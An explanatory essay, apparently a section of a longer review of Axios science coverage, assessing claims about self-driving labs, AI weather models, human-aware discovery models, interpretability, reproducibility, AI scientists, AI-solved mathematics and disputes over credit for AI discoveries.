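Axios reported in August 2024 that a new material takes on average 20 years and $100 million to get from discovery to large-scale manufacturing. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University, said self-driving labs could make the process 100 to 1,000 times faster. Work that now takes more than ten years might then take less than a few months and cost under $1 million.

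The item also gave a result from Abolhasani's own laboratory, which had learned more about catalytic reactions in five days than researchers usually do in six months. That is about 36 times faster, well short of even the lower forecast, and it measures something much narrower. According to NC State's *AI-Driven Lab Speeds Catalysis Research*, the five days were for one ligand, a molecule that helps to control a catalyst. The system, Fast-Cat, ran 60 experiments on each of six ligands already known from the research literature, to find better ways to use them. It hadn't yet discovered any new molecules.

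Faster experiments also don't speed up the rest of the process. Suppose half of the 20 years goes on laboratory work and half on building factories and testing products. If the laboratory work became 36 times faster, the total would fall to a little over ten years, and even instant experiments would leave ten. For Abolhasani's forecast to come true, every stage would have to become at least 100 times faster.

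Snyder reported that most self-driving labs were custom-built and ran experiments that were relatively easy to automate. They still had trouble with harsh conditions and with reactions that take several steps, which Abolhasani called "real chemistry". They had no standard hardware or software and far less training data than chatbots. The United States also lacked supply chains for the equipment and enough people with the right skills. Charles Yang, an adviser at the US Department of Energy, was more hopeful about the data, because a working lab can generate its own.

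By June 2026 NC State had lowered the claim slightly. *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026) puts the acceleration at "up to 100 times", the bottom of Abolhasani's range two years earlier. Its labs have become more capable. Rainbow can run up to 1,000 experiments a day on quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals already used in televisions. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and found brighter, lead-free versions of a thin semiconductor material. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* describes a successor to Fast-Cat that searches for catalysts.

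Some of the comparisons are still generous. Abolhasani compares one day of Rainbow's work to about seven years of academic literature, but the scientists who published that literature weren't running experiments around the clock, and Rainbow's designers could learn from their work.

The self-driving lab programme in Toronto that Snyder mentioned for its $200 million government grant now has 50 labs. But three years into a seven-year grant, its director described it as "still in the build phase" in the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026). *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, reports that adapting a lab to a new kind of experiment usually takes specialist engineers, and describes an attempt to hand some of that work to AI agents. Robots also need repairs, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. The labs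 have made some searches much faster, but they are too new to show whether materials will reach the market in less than 20 years.

### Weather forecasts

Axios also covered AI weather models, but Snyder's colleague Andrew Freedman probably did more of that work than she did. None of the three main stories can be firmly attributed to either of them, and the last came out in December 2024, after Axios Science had ended.

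A conventional forecast starts with the latest observations and uses equations from physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. This takes hours on a supercomputer. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, and can produce a forecast in minutes. Some models are hybrids. NeuralGCM, for example, uses physics equations for large-scale weather patterns and a neural network for other parts of the calculation.

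Forecasters can test AI weather models far sooner than chemists can test a predicted crystal. Axios' *AI weather and climate prediction face real-world tests* appeared in January 2024, when snowstorms approaching the United States were about to test DeepMind's GraphCast. Forecasters can check a prediction as soon as the forecast day arrives, using instruments that are already running, and they have a strong conventional model to compare it with. Chemists have to synthesize and analyze each predicted crystal separately, and the A-Lab dispute shows that they may still disagree about what they have made.

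Developers can also test a weather model on past weather. DeepMind trained its GenCast model on weather from 1979 to 2018, leaving later years for testing. GenCast produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows how likely different outcomes are. Axios' *New Google AI weather model beats most reliable forecast system* reported that it beat the leading European ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The story also included meteorologists' objection that GenCast's forecasts were 12 hours apart and could miss important weather in between.

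In July 2024, government agencies were not yet using AI models in daily forecasting. That month, Axios' *New Google AI weather and climate model improves accuracy* quoted Aaron Hill, a meteorologist at the University of Oklahoma, who said forecasters had only just begun to see the models' output regularly and needed time to learn when to trust it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025, and the US agency NOAA introduced AI global models that December. At the start of 2026, both were running AI models alongside their physics-based ones.

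## What did she report about AI that forms ideas, and about reproducibility and understanding?

People choose the questions that AlphaFold, GNoME and the weather models are used to answer. In August 2023, an unsigned Axios story covered a model meant to help choose the questions. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans of the University of Chicago built it to suggest which materials might have a useful property, or which existing drugs might treat a disease. Unlike most such models, it uses information about scientists as well as their findings.

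### Predicting what scientists will study next

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, start with a network in which each paper links its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through it. It might start at ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that can be reversed), pick a paper about it, pick one of that paper's authors, move to another of that author's papers and arrive at lead titanate. If many walks connect a property to a material, many scientists could link the two, because they have worked on both or know someone who has.

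The researchers then remove the authors' names and treat each walk as a sentence. Word2Vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, uses the walks to give every material and property a position. The model's predictions are the 50 materials closest to the property.

To test the model, Sourati and Evans trained it only on papers published before a cut-off date, usually 2001, and counted how many of its 50 predictions later became discoveries. They compared it with an older model that applies Word2Vec to the text of abstracts. Axios reported improvements of 50% to 400% over the older model. The paper reports improvements of about 100% for three energy-related properties and 43% for drugs across 100 diseases.

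The 400% figure comes from the COVID drug predictions, and it is too high. By the end of 2020, 19 of the model's 50 picks (38%) had entered a clinical trial, compared with five (10%) of the text model's. That is 3.8 times as many, or 280% more. Sourati and Evans wrote "350 to 400% higher", apparently confusing "times as many" with "percent more", and Axios repeated the top figure.

The older model learned from whole abstracts and the new one only from authors, materials and properties, although Axios said the older model had the same data but lacked "human awareness". When Sourati and Evans made the walks ignore authors, their model still beat the older one by a wide margin. They suspect that vague words in the abstracts misled the older model, which would mean that part of the improvement came from leaving those words out.

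"Discovery" also has a specific meaning in these tests, which Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) explain in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*. They reran the method on the data that Sourati and Evans had released. A material counts as a thermoelectric discovery when an abstract first mentions it together with thermoelectricity, the conversion of heat into electricity. A COVID drug counts once it enters a trial, whether or not it helps patients. The hormone progesterone counted as a success for the model because researchers started two trials of it.

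The model is therefore best understood as a good forecast of what scientists will study. In Wu and colleagues' data, 279 of 3,118 candidate drugs entered COVID trials by July 2021, so random picks would have been right about 9% of the time. The text model was right 12% of the time, and Sourati and Evans's model was right 42% of the time.

But the model could rank only 828 of the 3,720 materials that scientists linked to thermoelectricity between 2001 and 2018. Wu and colleagues found that taking more walks can make the predictions worse, and that the best number is usually clear only after the discoveries have happened. To choose the number, they propose checking whether the model's picks resemble materials already known to have the property. On average, this check came within two percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

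Axios reported that the model could also predict who would make future discoveries "with more than 40% precision". For thermoelectric and ferroelectric materials, 40% of the top 50 people it listed published a discovery within a year, but for solar-cell materials only 20% did. Anyone listed as an author counted as a discoverer, and people who already publish on a property are likely to publish on it again.

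### "Alien" ideas

Evans asked Axios, "Can we build more than a scoop machine?" A scoop machine would only tell scientists what their rivals were about to find. So he and Sourati also made the model look for ideas that scientists were likely to miss.

In a classic example, the information scientist Don Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. One group of papers had linked Raynaud's to thick blood, and another had shown that fish oil thins blood. Later experiments supported the idea.

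Sourati and Evans search for such gaps using a model with a setting that runs from −1 to 1. At −1 the model picks the materials most familiar to people who study the property, and at 1 it picks the least familiar, even if they are absurd. At 0 it picks materials only by how plausible their match to the property looks from the published text. The most promising range was 0.2 to 0.3, where the ideas were still plausible but scientists were unlikely to reach them soon.

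Axios reported that these "alien" ideas were "typically better than human ideas". They were better on theoretical scores, which Sourati and Evans could obtain for only about 45% of the properties. For thermoelectric materials, the score was a quantum-mechanical estimate of electrical performance. For diseases, it measured how close a drug was to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. Nobody tested the ideas in a laboratory for the study, and a good score is weaker evidence than Swanson had for fish oil.

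Evans told Axios that the findings only matter if they deliver results, and said he was working with several laboratories on experiments. Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development pointed to his own research suggesting that people may reject a machine's solution because it seems unintuitive, even when it is right. If so, the least intuitive ideas would be the hardest to get tested.

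Evans has since found signs that AI is pushing science the other way. In a study of 41.3 million papers, described by the University of Chicago, he and his colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists. The productivity gap may partly reflect who chooses to use AI. Still, one would expect the narrowing if most people use these tools to work faster on popular problems.

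### The "inexplicable middle"

A model may propose a good idea without anyone being able to explain how it arrived at it. Marinka Zitnik of Harvard told Axios in 2023 that such black boxes can keep research from moving beyond the laboratory. Snyder wrote about the problem again on August 22, 2024, in an item on attempts to look inside large language models.

Researchers can see every number in such a model, but a single artificial neuron rarely has a clear meaning, so they look for features, which are combinations of neurons. Anthropic found one for "inner conflict" in its Claude Sonnet model, close to features for relationship breakups and conflicting allegiances. When the researchers changed the strength of a feature, the model's answers changed, which shows that the feature affects the output rather than just correlating with it.

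Snyder made clear that this work covered only a small part of the models. Anthropic had mapped one layer of its model and OpenAI one layer near the end of GPT-4, and both had captured only a fraction of the concepts. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covered every layer of one version of its Gemma model, with 30 million features, but a longer list of features doesn't explain how they combine to produce an answer.

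Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Research, compared the gap to one in biology. Scientists understand the chemistry of DNA and can describe how animals behave, but much of what happens in between, such as how a cell develops, is still unclear. He called this an "inexplicable middle". In the longer version that Axios (2024) sent to its AI+ newsletter subscribers the next day, Lee asked why a model suddenly starts to recognise jokes once it reaches a certain size. He also said evaluating an AI model is "as mysterious as how to evaluate a human being".

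The comparison with biology is useful, but AI researchers, unlike biologists, can read and change any part of what they study and run it again under identical conditions. Even so, they have struggled to explain models fully. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that his team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now help Anthropic monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

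Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more about the world than they do. This is more likely when a model predicts well, because scientists can mistake accurate predictions for an explanation.

### Reproducibility and the London forum

In November 2024, Google DeepMind and the Royal Society held a forum on AI and science in London. The archived story about it has no byline, but the Prowly media database lists it among Snyder's Axios stories. Demis Hassabis told the audience that the scientific method was "maybe the greatest idea humans have ever had" and that researchers should apply it to AI, using techniques from neuroscience.

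The main warning came from Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford, who said researchers using AI had to recommit to basics such as reproducing results. Snyder added that some scientists were using AI tools without understanding their limits and that this could create a reproducibility crisis, but she didn't explain how.

One common cause is leakage, when information from the test gets into the training data. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from 100 test scans, but 30 of them are also in its training set. If it has memorised those 30 and gets half of the other 70 right, it scores 65%. Another hospital tries it on new patients and gets 50%, so the result doesn't reproduce even though nobody faked anything. Leakage can also be harder to spot, for example when the training and test sets contain different scans of the same patient.

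The A-Lab team lost one of its claimed successes because of leakage. The remedy is to test on answers that can't have been in the model's training data. CASP does this with unpublished protein structures, and Sourati and Evans did it with a cut-off date.

Private models pose a different problem because other scientists may be unable to examine or rerun them. Hassabis and Noble discussed AI in science again in May 2026 at the Nobel Prize's *The Future of Science With AI*, where the topics included transparency and the proprietary nature of AI tools.

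Snyder probably also wrote Axios' *New friction surfaces over replicating research* (2025), since the Prowly list includes a story with the same summary under a slightly different headline. The article is about medical research and doesn't mention AI, but it shows why replication is rare even though people praise it. Repeating a study costs money that could pay for a new one, and scientists build their careers on publishing new work. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, wanted at least 20% of the National Institutes of Health's budget to go to replication. Brian Nosek, who runs a nonprofit that supports such studies, suggested a single-digit percentage. If AI produces many more results without more money for checking them, the share that gets replicated will fall.

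### AI that does the research

In the August 2023 story, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory hoped for a general-purpose AI that could work on hundreds or thousands of scientific problems. He said such systems still needed a grasp of causality and scientific laws and called the existing work "the beginning of the beginning".

Developers have since built several systems, often called AI scientists, that do more of the research themselves. Snyder seems to have written little about them. None of the 21 stories on the Prowly list, which runs to May 2025, is about one, and her closest is the August 2024 item on self-driving labs. Axios' *AI copilots and robo-labs turbocharge research* (2024) covered AI assistants in the lab, but it refers to Snyder in the third person, so a colleague presumably wrote it. The article pointed out that many human discoveries came from failures, such as the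 contaminated dish that led to penicillin.

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system of several AI agents built on the Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent runs tournaments in which the hypotheses compete in simulated debates. The system uses the reasons for wins and losses to improve the next round.

Its best-known test came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. According to Google DeepMind, his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not yet published the answer. The system produced five ranked explanations in two days, and the top one matched the team's.

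This is a real success. Keeping the answer unpublished was a sensible precaution against leakage, although earlier papers could still have contained useful clues. But Penadés could recognise the right explanation at once because his team had already done the experiments. For a new question, researchers would have to do the experiments afterwards, perhaps for all five explanations. Tech Brew (2025) reported that some researchers thought the system fell short of Google's hype. Google DeepMind itself now describes checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

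Nature published a paper on Google's system in May 2026, and Google DeepMind (2026) made the system available to individual researchers. BioWorld's *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method* (2026) covered that paper and another Nature published the same day, about a second system that handles research from hypothesis to data analysis.

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates ideas for machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about chatbots, criticised Sakana's 2024 claim to have automated science, contrasting it with the work of David Baker's group, which used a model to design proteins but then made the proteins to check whether the model was right.

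The AI Scientist has improved since then. In 2025 workshop reviewers scored one of three papers by a later version high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew the paper as planned. Nature published a paper on the system in 2026. Passing review shows that the system can meet a workshop's standard, but reviewers mostly just read a paper and seldom repeat its experiments.

### Mathematics

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where results are easiest to check. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported in July that two DeepMind systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the level of a silver medal. In February 2026, entrants in a challenge called First Proof had a week to get their models to solve ten research problems, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta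 Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had asked how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. He thought a regular grid was about the best arrangement, which would mean that the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Hulick explains in *How AI solved an open math problem* that the model found a more complicated arrangement in which the number grows faster. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood called it "a beautiful piece of mathematics".

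Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026) that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had produced new results in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that three contained a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of these unsolved problems.

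Noble's concern about reproducing results is much easier to address in mathematics. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, and anyone can rerun the check, whether a person or a black box wrote the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the startup Axiom Math that translates a problem into Lean and then proves it. People still have to check that the translated problem is the one they wanted solved. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers still have to test a hypothesis about superbugs in the laboratory.

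### Who made the discovery?

At the time of the London forum, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told Axios that scientists should stop using phrases like "AI discovered new protein structures". Newman-Griffis said that people design the algorithms, choose the training data and interpret the results, and that leaving those people out makes AI seem impossible to understand or control. Axios had used similar wording about GNoME a year earlier.

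The objection is strongest where people do most of the work around a prediction, as with AlphaFold and GNoME. It is weaker for the Erdős conjecture, where a model found the decisive construction. It is fair to say that an AI model disproved the conjecture, even though people built the model and chose the problem. The division of work is fairly clear for Axiom's proofs, where the system produces the formal proof and mathematicians write the article that explains it. The Washington Post reported that more than 2,300 people had signed the Leiden Declaration, which sets out guidelines for using AI in mathematics ethically and transparently.

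A short account of an AI discovery can hide a dispute over whether the finding was new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

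Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If both accounts are right, two groups found the same system independently. A detailed record of what people told the agents to look for would help settle how much of the credit belongs to Claude. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.
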